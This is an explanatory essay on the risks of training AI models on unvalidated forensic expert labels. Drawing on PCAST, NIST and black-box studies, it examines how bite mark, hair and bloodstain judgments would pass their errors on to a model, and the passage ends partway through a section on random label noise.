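# Training AI on expert labels that were never validated

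## What it takes to validate an expert method

Many AI systems learn from answers that human experts have supplied. To build a program that reads chest X-rays, for example, developers typically train it on thousands of images that radiologists have marked as healthy or diseased, until its answers resemble theirs. The program's accuracy depends heavily on how accurate the experts are. In some professions this is unknown, because nobody has tested the experts' methods on enough cases where the right answer was available from another source. In a few, researchers have run these tests and the methods performed badly.

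In bite mark comparison, for example, a forensic dentist looks at a photograph of an injury and a cast of a suspect's teeth, and gives an opinion on whether those teeth could have made the mark. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten thousand such pairs, each labeled with the dentist's opinion. If the training goes well, the model will predict what a dentist would say about a new pair, but nothing in the training data establishes who bit the victim.

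### How a model uses labels

Supervised learning, the kind of training at issue here, needs examples in pairs: an input x (the photograph and a scan of the cast) and a label y (the answer the model should give). The model itself is a function f with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. At first its outputs are close to arbitrary. The training program feeds in an input, compares the output with the label, computes a penalty for the difference (the "loss", L) and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would shrink the penalty. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times, looking for the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples:

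(1/n) × Σ L( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

This formula includes only the label, not the truth. If each y is a dentist's verdict, then with unlimited data and a standard loss, the best possible f gives the probability that a dentist would reach each verdict on x. That probability matches the probability that the suspect did it only to the extent that dentists' verdicts follow the facts.

Developers often call their labels "ground truth". The term suits aerial mapping, where somebody can visit the site and check what the photograph shows, but nobody has made a comparable check of dentists' verdicts. Known truth here means a fact that somebody established independently of the examiner's judgment, for instance because the experimenter made the mark.

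### What the examiners do

*Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022) is a literature review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. It describes the procedure for analyzing bite marks, following the 2018 guidelines of the American Board of Forensic Odontology. The examiner first decides whether the injury is a bite by looking for the two arches, a midline and the marks of single teeth. The examiner then examines the mark's size, shape and anomalies, and compares it with the suspect's teeth and with "foils", the teeth of people who are not suspects. To compare them, examiners often lay a transparent outline of the teeth over the photograph or take test bites in wax. They may conclude that the suspect is excluded, that the suspect is not excluded, or that the comparison is inconclusive. The board no longer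 approves the use of the word "match".

Identifying a person from a bite mark works only if front teeth differ enough between people, skin preserves the differences, and an examiner can identify them from a bruise. Sauerwein and colleagues found that the data support none of these premises.

In hair microscopy, an examiner mounts a hair from the crime scene and hairs from a suspect on slides and views them side by side under a comparison microscope. The examiner compares their colour, thickness, pigment distribution, central core and surface scales, then concludes that the crime-scene hair could, or could not, have come from the suspect. The strength of "could have" as evidence depends on how many other people's hairs would look the same, which the examiner can't learn from comparing these hairs.

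Bloodstain pattern analysis tries to establish what happened as well as where the blood came from. Part of it is geometry. A drop that strikes a flat surface at an angle leaves an ellipse, and the ratio of its width to its length approximates the sine of the angle of impact, a rule that a physicist can check with a ruler. Lines through the long axes of several stains cross roughly where the blood came from. The rest is classification, which depends on trained judgment. The examiner uses the size, shape and spread of the stains to judge whether they came from a blow, a swung weapon or contact with a wet surface, and then reconstructs what people did in the room.

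The committee that wrote the National Academies' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) listed all three under a single heading, "pattern/experience evidence".

### Agreement and accuracy

An examiner can be reliable in several senses, and people often confuse them when arguing about forensic methods. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), distinguishes three. A method is repeatable if the same examiner gets the same result when examining the same material again. It is reproducible if different examiners get the same result. It is accurate if examiners get the right result, both when the samples share a source and when they do not. PCAST wanted a measured probability for each.

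Ten invented cases show how far they can come apart. In half of them the suspect made the mark.

| Case | Did the suspect make the mark? | Examiner A | Examiner A, a month later | Examiner B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No | Wrong |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | No | Wrong |
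| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| 8 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| 9 | No | No | No | No | Right |
| 10 | No | No | No | No | Right |

Repeatability and reproducibility are both ten out of ten, but accuracy is only five out of ten. The examiners answer "yes" for three of the five biters and for three of the five people who bit nobody, so a "yes" gives no information about who did it.

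Two bite-mark examiners can agree and both be wrong, even when they work in good faith. Suppose both learned from the same teacher that a gap in the bruise means a missing tooth. Something caught between the tooth and the skin also leaves a gap, so the rule will mislead both of them on the same cases. This is called shared error. Random label error, which happens when an examiner is tired or misreads a photograph, is unrelated to the features of the case and shows up as disagreement between examiners.

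Disagreement between examiners sets a minimum for their average error rate. If two examiners give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so a pair who disagree on 30% of cases have an average error rate of at least 15%. But a pair who never disagree could have any error rate.

### Black-box studies

To measure accuracy, researchers have to test examiners on cases where the truth is known. For methods that rest on judgment, PCAST recommended the black-box study. The researchers prepare pairs of samples, one "questioned" and one "known", and record which pairs share a source. Many examiners each compare many pairs without access to that record and report a conclusion for each pair. The study is called "black-box" because the researchers score these conclusions without trying to find out how examiners reached them. The false positive rate is the share of different-source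 pairs that examiners wrongly attribute to one source. Sensitivity is the share of same-source pairs that they correctly attribute to one source. Both measures are necessary, since an examiner who always says "same source" has perfect sensitivity. PCAST's model for such studies was an FBI study of fingerprint comparison with 169 examiners and 744 pairs of prints.

Small studies can make a method look more accurate than it is. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the conventional upper bound on the error rate is the p at which that chance drops to 5%. With no errors in 100 tests, the bound is 3%. With no errors in ten, it is 26%, so ten correct answers in a row are compatible with an examiner who is wrong a quarter of the time.

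A method's error rate also depends on how abstentions are counted. PCAST gave the extreme example of a method that returns 990 inconclusive results and ten false positives in a thousand tests. Its error rate could be reported as 1%, even though every definite answer was wrong. PCAST therefore wanted error rates calculated only over conclusive answers. Most studies are more lenient. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) reports that almost all of them score "inconclusive" as a correct answer and drop samples that an examiner declares unsuitable for comparison. Examiners also skip items, probably not at random.

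In a palm print study that Khan and Carriquiry reanalysed, when one examiner called a comparison inconclusive, another reached a decision on the same item 61% of the time, so the items were not all impossible to judge. Their models suggest that a reported error rate of 0.4% could be at least 8.4% after allowing for missing answers, and over 28% if "inconclusive" also counts as missing. These estimates depend on modelling assumptions, because researchers who run black-box studies seldom release the data needed to resolve the question. All three rates come from the same set of answers, so a developer who copies the lowest into a description of the training data has chosen how to treat abstentions, perhaps without noticing.

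### The tests of 2009 and 2016

According to the 2009 National Academies committee, validating a method means finding out how reliable it is under different conditions and where its limits lie, starting from a clear hypothesis that an experiment could contradict. Many forensic disciplines had not done this, and the committee found that some relied on observation, experience and reasoning, without experiments designed to test their uncertainty and reliability.

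PCAST turned this general demand into a specification. It distinguished foundational validity (can the method work, in principle?) from validity as applied (did this examiner carry it out properly in this case, and describe its strength honestly?). Foundational validity requires a consistent procedure for picking out features, comparing them and declaring an association, and it requires measurements of the false positive rate and sensitivity from more than one independent group. The studies behind those measurements have to meet further conditions:

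- The samples resemble casework in quality and come from relevant populations, and there are enough samples and examiners to estimate an error rate.
- Neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with knows the answers.
- The researchers fix the design and analysis in advance.
- The people who run the study have no stake in how it comes out.
- Other scientists can get at the data.

PCAST argued that certificates, professional societies, codes of ethics and long experience cannot substitute for an error rate. Showing that the objects themselves are unique is not enough either. PCAST cited a study of 39 pairs of the same model of running shoe, all worn by one runner, whose author found small differences between the treads. Treads will differ if one looks closely enough, but that doesn't show how often an examiner with a partial print gets the source wrong, which is what matters for a court or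 a training set.

PCAST also criticized the firearms examiners' official theory of identification. Under that theory, an examiner may declare a common origin when two toolmarks are in "sufficient agreement". Agreement is sufficient when the examiner considers a different origin a practical impossibility, so the examiner's certainty is the criterion for a correct identification.

NIST later adopted similar criteria for its own reviews. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2020), in *NIST Scientific Foundation Reviews*, ask whether researchers used materials with known values, whether the samples were large enough to support the claims, and whether the results would hold under casework conditions.

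Practitioners have objected to outsiders judging their methods. In *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, forensic dentists complained that NIST's bite mark review misused terminology and generalised too broadly, and that NIST should have asked odontologists with a range of views to comment on its main findings. The objection has some merit. Sauerwein and colleagues, who wrote the review, acknowledged that none of them was a forensic odontologist, although odontologists helped to plan the workshop that fed into it, and people who do the work know best what a realistic test case looks like. That expertise helps in designing a test, but it can't replace the test's result. PCAST held that whether a comparison method works is a question for measurement science, on which practitioners' own confidence counts for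 little. NIST's final version, in March 2023, reached the same conclusions as the draft.

### Why a profession can be confident and wrong

Thousands of careful people can practise a method for decades without noticing that it does not work. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives a convincing explanation. The two psychologists came from rival camps, Klein having documented the good intuitions of firefighters and Kahneman the bad intuitions of most people. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something in memory. This requires an environment with regular cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

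Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. The infants showed signs of the infection, and the nurses soon learned whether they had been right. People who pick individual stocks meet neither condition very well, because the price would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

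Confidence does not distinguish experts with reliable judgment, like the nurse, from those without it, like the stock picker. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often depends more on how consistent the information is than on how good it is. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the officer school indicated that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt sure of them.

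Bite mark examiners work from irregular cues, because skin stretches, swells and heals. They also get almost no feedback, since the right answer in casework usually never becomes known. PCAST illustrates this problem with a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit, who testified that the error rate was one in 11 million because the bureau had made 11 million identifications and knew of one mistake.

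When a dentist testifies that a suspect's teeth fit a bite mark and the jury convicts, the conviction does not independently confirm the match, because it rests partly on the dentist's testimony. An examiner who learns from such verdicts is in what Kahneman and Klein, borrowing from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, call a "wicked" environment, one in which experience teaches the wrong lesson. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

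The history of bite mark analysis fits this account. A British dentist who had people bite into food concluded in 1960 that courts should never admit tooth marks in flesh as evidence of identity. After a California court accepted such evidence in *People v. Marx* in 1975, admitting it became the norm. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *The Tooth Fairy Science of Bite Mark Comparisons* quotes a 2016 paper's argument that the courts persuaded the dentists they could identify people from bite marks, rather than the reverse. DNA testing eventually provided independent feedback, but years late and only in cases where testable material had survived.

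Forensic dentists are still competent at other tasks. They routinely identify human remains from dental records, with the full set of teeth in front of them. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise. They think professionals normally have real skill at some tasks, none at others that look similar, and no inner sense of where their skill ends.

One result in their article counts in favour of training on expert opinion. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgments. On new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A formula treats identical cases identically, so it removes a clinician's random error, but it would still repeat any error the clinicians shared. The clinicians' judgments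 in this study had some validity, and Goldberg could see the improvement only because he had diagnoses assigned independently of them.

### Three states of a method

"Unvalidated" covers several situations that call for different responses. In one, the method may have been tested and failed. PCAST put bite mark comparison in this group, calling the field "far from meeting" the standard for foundational validity. Training a model on more of dentists' bite mark judgments makes it better at imitating dentists, but no better at identifying who made a bite mark.

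Other methods work, though less well than their practitioners have claimed. Fingerprint comparison, the standard example, is useful, but the FBI's own studies point to a false identification rate of perhaps one in several hundred, far higher than the claimed one in 11 million. Labels from such a method can be worth training on if the developer keeps the measured error rate with them and does not treat them as facts.

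Some methods, or parts of methods, have never been properly tested. In October 2015 the standards committee for firearms and toolmarks said it knew of no study of whether the discipline as a whole could correctly sort evidence by class characteristics, the features that a whole make of tool or gun has in common. Such labels might be excellent, but a developer can't tell from the labels themselves, and PCAST would give them no weight in a case until somebody measures their accuracy. An untested method needs a black-box study before anyone can say whether its labels are worth collecting, whereas PCAST thought bite mark comparison had such poor prospects that it advised against spending much on trying to rescue it.

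## What tests of bite mark, hair and bloodstain examiners found

Of the three methods, only bloodstain pattern analysis has had a large black-box study. Bite mark researchers have mostly tested the method's premises one at a time, and the best-known study of the examiners measured whether they agreed, with no way to tell who was right. The evidence on hair comes mainly from a DNA check of FBI casework and a review of what FBI examiners told juries. The percentages from these studies measure different things, so they shouldn't be used to rank the methods, but they give a fair idea of how labels from each method would go wrong.

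### Teeth and skin

The first premise of bite mark comparison is that people's front teeth differ enough to tell them apart. Its best-known support was a 1984 paper by Rawson and colleagues, who measured 397 bites in wax and estimated that the chance of two people's bites having the same measurements was less than one in six trillion. PCAST pointed out that they never compared the bites with one another. They took 12 measurements from each bite and assumed, without evidence, that the measurements were unrelated.

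That assumption greatly affects how rare a set of teeth appears to be. Suppose one person in ten has a rotated left incisor and one in ten has a rotated right incisor. One person in a hundred has both if the two are unrelated, but the figure could be close to one in ten if a crowded jaw tends to rotate them together. The error compounds when 12 measurements are combined.

Mary Bush, a forensic dentist at the University at Buffalo, and her colleagues made the comparison that Rawson had skipped. They scanned 344 dental casts with a laser and compared every pair, 58,996 in all. Under Rawson's assumptions, the chance of finding even one five-tooth match was below one in a million. They found 32, or about one per 1,800 pairs. The scans of clean casts were also far more precise than any measurement of a bruise. Sauerwein and colleagues recount that the British dentist who had people bite into food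 in 1960 came across a set of teeth from outside his experiment that fitted the marks "just as perfectly" as the teeth that had made them.

AAFS replied that uniqueness doesn't matter, because odontologists stopped naming the biter years ago and a feature can be useful without being unique, as height and eye colour are. This is right in principle. A trait that one person in fifty has would rule out the other 49. But the examiner has to know how common the trait is, and NIST noted when it announced its review that nobody had done population studies of how common particular features of the biting edges are. Without those numbers, "not excluded" could apply to a few people in a town or to half of them.

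Bush's laboratory also tested the second premise, that skin records the differences. University at Buffalo's *Bitemark evidence can send wrong person to prison, death row* (2023) describes the work, which began in 2006. The team used a mold of Bush's own teeth to bite 23 cadavers. They photographed each bitten body part in several positions, because an attacker may bite an arm in one position and an examiner may photograph it in another. No two of the 23 marks had the same measurements.

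Sauerwein and colleagues list the kinds of distortion researchers have seen in bite marks. The arch flattens or narrows, teeth look rotated, and a gap can appear where the biter has none. Posture also affects the mark. Lewis and Marroquin pressed partial dental stamps onto the shoulders of 40 volunteers who held their arms in one of four positions. Tooth widths were off by as much as 53.8% and arch widths by as much as 41.9%. The distortion also varied along the arch, so an examiner can't correct for it by enlarging or shrinking the photograph.

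Sauerwein and colleagues think that experiments on cadavers probably make bite mark comparison look more accurate than it is, because cadavers don't struggle, bruise or heal. Even with cadavers, Miller and colleagues found that about 16% of the sets of teeth from people who had not made the bite could not be ruled out. At that rate, if the police had 20 suspects and one was guilty, about three innocent people would remain suspects.

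AAFS objected that NIST treated distortion as a problem everywhere on the body, without asking whether firmer areas might hold a usable mark, or whether distortion is ever bad enough to make a child's bite look like an adult's. These are good questions, because a coarse feature such as the size of the arch might well be preserved when the position of each tooth is not, and researchers could test that. AAFS also defended exclusion as a safeguard against convicting the innocent. However, an exclusion rests on the same premises as an inclusion. If one set of teeth can leave 23 different marks, an examiner who sees a mismatch may be excluding the person who made the bite, so labels of "excluded" are in doubt as well as labels of "not excluded".

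### Thirty-nine dentists and a hundred injuries

In *Construct Validity of Bitemark Assessments Using the ABFO Bitemark Decision Tree*, Freeman and Pretty (2015) studied the first step in the examiner's procedure, deciding whether an injury is a bite. They invited 103 dentists certified by the American Board of Forensic Odontology to examine 100 injuries online, and 39 finished. The dentists saw at least two photographs of each injury, one with a scale, and had no other information about the case. They used the board's new flow chart to decide whether there was enough evidence for an opinion, then whether the injury was a human bite, suggestive of one, or not one, and then whether separate arches and tooth marks were visible.

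The journalist Radley Balko obtained the results and reported them in *A bite mark matching advocacy group just conducted a study ...* (2015). He wrote that the dentists, who averaged 20 years' experience, were unanimous on the first question for only four of 100 injuries. At least 90% of the dentists agreed on that question for 20 injuries. That number fell to 16 after the second question and to eight after the third. Balko is a critic of the field, and he calculated some of these figures from the raw data with help from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners. Sauerwein and colleagues give the same final figure of 8%.

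The photographs came from real cases, and for many of them nobody had ever established whether teeth made the mark. Freeman and Pretty could therefore only count how many dentists gave the most common answer. Disagreement still limits how accurate the dentists could have been, because those who gave different answers about the same injury can't all have been right. On 62 of the injuries, fewer than 75% of the dentists gave the most common answer after the second question, though some of the others may only have preferred the hedge "suggestive of a bite" to a firm answer.

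In a 2016 study by Reesu and Brown, members of the British Association for Forensic Odontology disagreed about whether marks were bites, whether a human or an animal had made them, and whether the biter was an adult or a child. Some members changed their answers when they saw the same marks eight weeks later. These changes are partly random error, which a developer could reduce by averaging many answers. Disagreement between dentists is harder to interpret, because they may apply different thresholds for calling a mark a bite. Averaging their answers would then produce a compromise between those thresholds, and there is no particular reason to think the compromise is correct.

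AAFS complained that NIST had not checked whether participants in such studies had clear criteria or any calibration, and that one of NIST's main references was unpublished and not peer reviewed. AAFS argued that the studies may have exposed poor training and that the method itself could still be sound. Even if so, poor training would be a problem for anyone collecting labels, because the labels would come from the dentists whose training AAFS doubts.

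AAFS also hoped for standards on recognizing bite marks, so that odontologists could calibrate their judgments. But *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* reports that the US body that coordinates forensic standards changed the remit of its odontology subcommittee soon after NIST's final review, and that the subcommittee no longer develops standards on recognizing, comparing or identifying bite marks.

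### A few bad dentists?

Bush and her colleagues counted 26 people wrongly convicted primarily because of a bite mark, at least three of whom went to death row. *Epidermis and Enamel* (Barsley, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed defence of the profession against such lists. It reviews 27 cases that the press often cites. Seven of the 27 people never stood trial. Most of the cases were 20 to 40 years old, and eight odontologists had worked on 21 of the 27. In the cases that ended in conviction, Barsley and colleagues also found mistaken eyewitnesses, misconduct by officials, and defence lawyers who failed to call their own expert. They add that odontologists helped undo some of the damage. After an Oklahoma jury convicted Gregory Wilhoit of murder in 1987, eleven odontologists, working independently and without pay, concluded that he had not made the bite.

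Some of this is persuasive, because wrongful convictions usually have several causes and a list of exonerations doesn't show how many bite mark opinions were correct. AAFS calls the number that DNA later confirmed an important unanswered question. But Barsley and colleagues make the same mistake in reverse when they argue from the Innocence Project's figures that a trial with DNA evidence is much more likely to end in a wrongful conviction than a trial with bite mark evidence. Those figures are counts of bad cases, and they can't support a claim about likelihood without the number of trials of each kind.

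The first case in their own table is also hard to blame on a few rogue experts. Two odontologists testified in Virginia that Keith Harward had made the bite marks on a victim, and two dentists whom the defence consulted agreed. Another dentist, who reviewed 1,000 suspects, had excluded all of them, including Harward. More than thirty years after the conviction, DNA identified a different man. Four of the five experts had been wrong, two on each side, so a developer who used the majority view as the label would have recorded the wrong person.

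Barsley and colleagues concede that "a collective sensitivity and specificity can never be determined" for bite mark evidence, because there is no standard to check opinions against and odontologists will not form opinions uniformly. If they are right, nobody will ever know how often bite mark labels are correct. This seems slightly too pessimistic, since Bush knew whose teeth had made her 23 marks because they were her own. The harder problem, which AAFS and NIST both acknowledge, is getting ethics approval for tests that use living skin and realistic force.

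### Nine hairs out of eighty

There is better evidence that hair microscopy contains real information. *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs* (Houck and Budowle, 2002) reviewed 170 examinations of human hairs received by the FBI Laboratory between 1996 and 2000. In 80 of them, examiners had made a microscopic association, meaning they could not tell the questioned hair from the known person's. Houck and Budowle compared these results with tests of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers and laboratories can often recover from a hair without its root. The DNA excluded the known person in nine of the 80.

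That is 11%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 6% to 20% because there were so few hairs. Relatives on the mother's side share mitochondrial DNA, and so do some unrelated people, so the test can prove that two hairs came from different people but not that they came from the same person. Some of the other 71 associations may therefore also be wrong, which would make the true figure higher.

The 11% is the share of declared associations that were wrong, not a false positive rate in PCAST's sense, and it depends on which hairs the police send in. If nine out of ten submitted hairs came from the suspect, an examiner who declared an association every time, without looking, would be wrong in only 10% of cases. So the nine errors in 80 can't show by themselves how well the examiners could tell different people's hairs apart. Houck and Budowle do report that the two methods were consistent when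 they cleared somebody, which is some evidence that the examiners were seeing real differences between hairs.

They concluded that the study showed hair microscopy was useful, especially in combination with DNA. PCAST cited the same nine hairs as a reason to doubt the method. Defenders of microscopy reply that it resembles blood typing. If a stain and a suspect are both type A, the typing was correct even if DNA later shows that the blood was someone else's. Similarly, two people can have hair that looks the same, and an examiner who says so has made no mistake. By that reasoning, the nine associations were errors only if "association" meant "same person". The same comparison may therefore produce a good label if it is recorded as "these hairs look alike", but it produces a bad one if it is recorded as "this hair is the suspect's".

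Direct tests on hairs of known origin are scarce. In *A Comparison Study of Hair Examination Methodologies* (2004), microscopy matched four of five samples to the right volunteer and misidentified the fifth. With only five samples, that result is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. PCAST later listed hair microscopy, bite mark analysis and footwear analysis among the methods for which it had found no suitable empirical studies.

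### From a group to a person

How far a matching hair should move a jury depends on how many people have hair like it. Call that share of the population g. If the suspect left the hair, the examiner should find an association nearly every time. If somebody else did, the examiner will find one with probability g. The odds that the suspect is the source therefore change like this:

odds after = odds before × (1/g)

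The Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison* recounts the trial of Gary Nelson in Georgia, in which an expert made up g. The director of a state crime laboratory testified that a hair on a murdered child could have come from only about 120 of the county's 60,000 Black residents, including Nelson, which makes g one in 500. Even if the number had been sound, and the hair had been the only evidence, 119 other people would have been as likely as Nelson to be the source. The prosecutor told the jury that the hairs had the same origin.

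The number was not sound. The director had never examined the hair. The FBI had examined it and reported that it was unsuitable for significant comparison, but Nelson's lawyers did not see that report at the time. A former head of the FBI's hair unit later swore that the hair could have come from any Black person, which puts g close to one and means the evidence had almost no value. Nelson spent 11 years on death row before the Georgia Supreme Court overturned his conviction.

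FBI examiners also routinely overstated their findings. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90% of Cases* (2015), a news release from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, gives the first results of a review of pre-2000 work that the association carried out with the FBI, the Justice Department and the Innocence Project. The reviewers found erroneous statements in 257 (96%) of the 268 trials where an examiner's testimony had helped to incriminate the defendant. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports. Thirty-three of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and by 2015 the states had executed nine of the defendants in the capital cases reviewed. By 2018, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, the review had covered 484 cases and found erroneous statements in 93% of them.

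The 96% describes errors in testimony, although people sometimes quote it as the share of hairs that examiners got wrong. The reviewers read transcripts and did not re-examine the hairs, so an examiner who correctly found two hairs indistinguishable but exaggerated what that meant would be counted as having made an error. The review therefore gives no accuracy rate for microscopy, but it does show that the exaggeration was systematic. Over 25 years, the FBI also taught several hundred state and local examiners in two-week courses that used some of the same flawed language. Labels from those examiners would share a tendency to overstate the strength of the evidence, so collecting more of them would not cancel out the error.

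In the doctoral thesis *Forensic hair analysis. Why bother?* (2025), Airlie, who also developed a hair classifier called HairNet, argues that the root cause of the FBI's failures was management, not the science. The review is partly compatible with this, since it faulted examiners' statements about their comparisons, which better supervision could have prevented. But no manager could have supplied the correct value of g, because nobody had measured it, and better management would not have changed the results for the nine hairs that DNA excluded. Poor supervision and missing research both seem to have contributed.

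Faulty hair evidence did more harm than faulty bite mark evidence, probably partly because hair evidence was so common. NACDL reports that it played a part in 74 of the first 329 convictions overturned by DNA evidence. The Death Penalty Information Center cites a National Registry of Exonerations count of at least 129 exonerated people whose convictions rested partly on hair comparison, 15 of whom had been sentenced to death.

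### Seventy-five bloodstain analysts

Bloodstain analysis has the most informative test of the three. In *Black Box Evaluation of Bloodstain Pattern Analysis Conclusions*, Hicklin, Winer and colleagues (2021) recruited 75 practising analysts from 14 countries and showed them photographs from a pool of 192 bloodstain patterns. Of these patterns, 123 came from controlled experiments, so the researchers knew how they had been made. The other 69 came from closed cases, and the researchers used them only to measure agreement.

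For each pattern, analysts marked a series of possible classifications, such as a drip or a splash, as "definitive", "included" or "excluded". "Included" meant that the evidence was inconclusive, and the researchers scored that answer as neither right nor wrong. Analysts also answered "yes", "possible" or "no" to questions about what had happened, and wrote short conclusions in their own words.

Where the cause was known, 11.2% of the classifications were wrong and 30.1% were indeterminate. As with the palm print study in the previous section, the error rate depends on how abstentions are counted. Of the definite answers to classifications and questions combined, 17% were wrong. The error rate was lower on the prompts where the research team's analysts judged that a mistake would matter most in a real case, at 9.0% for classifications and 5.8% for questions.

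Some of the errors were about terminology. Analysts called splash patterns drip patterns 34% of the time, which Hicklin and colleagues attributed to a lack of agreement on where one category ends and the other begins. A developer could remove much of that error by merging the two categories or defining them better. Analysts also disagree about how the blood got there. In the case of David Camm in the United States, the prosecution's analysts said the stains on his clothing were spatter from a gunshot, while the defence's analysts said he had picked them up while helping his wounded children.

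Hicklin and colleagues also found that a second analyst repeated a first analyst's wrong definitive classification 17.7% of the time, and a wrong exclusion of the true cause 34.1% of the time. If mistakes fell at random across analysts and patterns, the repeat rate would be near the overall error rate of 11%, so some patterns evidently mislead more than one person. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the work, calls the repeat rates particularly concerning in *Study Reports Error Rates for Bloodstain Pattern Analysis* (2022), because laboratories commonly rely on a second analyst to catch errors.

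Larger groups did much better. A majority of analysts contradicted the known cause on only nine of 392 classification prompts, or 2.3%, and never on the most consequential ones. When at least 95% of them agreed, they were never wrong. Combining many analysts' labels for training would therefore cancel out most of the error, but not all of it. Each of those prompts drew about 30 answers. If every analyst had an independent 11% chance of error, a wrong majority among 30 would occur less than once in ten million prompts. Nine wrong majorities in 392 must come largely from errors the analysts share, which adding more answers from similar analysts would not remove.

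Hicklin and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise error rates for casework. Their analysts worked from photographs alone, without facts about the case or a colleague to review their conclusions, and had to use multiple-choice answers that the discipline does not normally use. The participants were volunteers, and nearly half handled fewer than five bloodstain cases a year. It is hard to say whether these factors raised or lowered the measured error rates, since a visit to the scene might help an analyst but a detective's theory of the crime might mislead one. Of the 47 participants who answered a survey afterwards, 72% thought the patterns were about as difficult as casework and 23% thought them harder.

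Error rates also depend on the surface. *Advancements and challenges in bloodstain pattern analysis* (Balbudhe, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Taylor and colleagues in which analysts misclassified 23.4% of patterns on fabric. The review calls for some caution because it wrongly gives the number of analysts in Hicklin's study as 50, but a higher error rate on fabric is plausible because cloth soaks up blood and blurs the edges of a stain. A developer could not assume that labels for stains on shirts were as good as labels for stains on smooth walls.

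### How the labels compare

The table covers the judgments a developer would be most likely to use as labels. It leaves out recognizing bite marks, as opposed to comparing them with a suspect's teeth, because Freeman and Pretty measured examiners' agreement on that task and none of these studies measured accuracy on it.

| State of the labels | Judgment | Main evidence | Reported by | How the labels go wrong |
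|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no signal | Whose teeth made a bite mark | One set of teeth left 23 marks with different measurements | University at Buffalo | Skin loses most of the information, so examiners can be wrong individually or together |
| Signal overclaimed | Whose hair it is | DNA excluded 9 of 80 associations; 257 of 268 trials contained erroneous testimony | Houck and Budowle; NACDL | Examiners present a possible source as the probable or only one |
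| Signal noisy but real | What caused a bloodstain | 11.2% of classifications were wrong, but the majority was wrong on only 9 of 392 prompts | Hicklin and colleagues | Mostly scattered mistakes and confused categories, with some shared error |

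## What a model learns from wrong labels

For one of the patterns in *Accuracy and reproducibility of conclusions by forensic bloodstain pattern analysts* (Hicklin, Winer and colleagues, 2021), a member of the research team coughed blood onto cardboard. Forty-three analysts judged whether it was an impact pattern, the kind that a gunshot or a blow from a club produces. Sixteen said it definitely was, 23 thought it possible, and only four correctly excluded it. A model trained on these answers would learn mostly from wrong or undecided labels.

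### Learning the proportions

Suppose the developer drops the undecided answers. That leaves 20 labels for this pattern, of which 80% are "impact". The model outputs a number f, its probability for "impact". The usual loss for this kind of task, cross-entropy, charges −log f when the label is "impact" and −log(1 − f) when it is "not impact". If a share q of the labels are "impact", the average penalty is

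−q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f)

The slope of this curve is −q/f + (1 − q)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = q, so the penalty is smallest there. The best-fitting model therefore gives an 80% probability of impact to a stain that came from a cough. If the developer had kept the undecided answers as a third category, the best fit would be 37% "impact", 53% "undecided" and 9% "not impact". Neither calculation uses the stain's actual cause. Answers from a thousand more analysts of the same kind would only make the estimates of these proportions more precise.

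A model uses the same parameters for every picture, so its answer for one stain also depends on how analysts labeled other stains that look like it. This can make the model more accurate than its labels, depending on how the mistakes are spread over the cases.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes a model's risk, which is how often its predictions differ from the truth, from its disagreement rate, which is how often they differ from the labels of someone who may be wrong. Training on examiners' labels lowers the disagreement rate but not necessarily the risk.

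### Random flips

The most favourable case is a yes-or-no question on which examiners slip at random. Let p be the probability that the true answer is "yes" for cases that look a certain way, and suppose every label has the same chance r of being flipped, whatever the case. A "yes" label can then arise in two ways, from a true "yes" that the examiner got right or a true "no" that the examiner got wrong:

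observed share of "yes" = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = r + (1 − 2r)p

Subtracting one half from both sides, as in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021), shows what happens to the decision:

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½)

As long as the examiners' error rate r is below one half, 1 − 2r is positive, so the observed share of "yes" labels falls on the same side of one half as the true share p. If examiners are wrong 20% of the time, a true share of 90% produces 74% "yes" labels, and a true share of 10% produces 26%. A model that picks the more likely answer therefore makes the same choice as it would with perfect labels.

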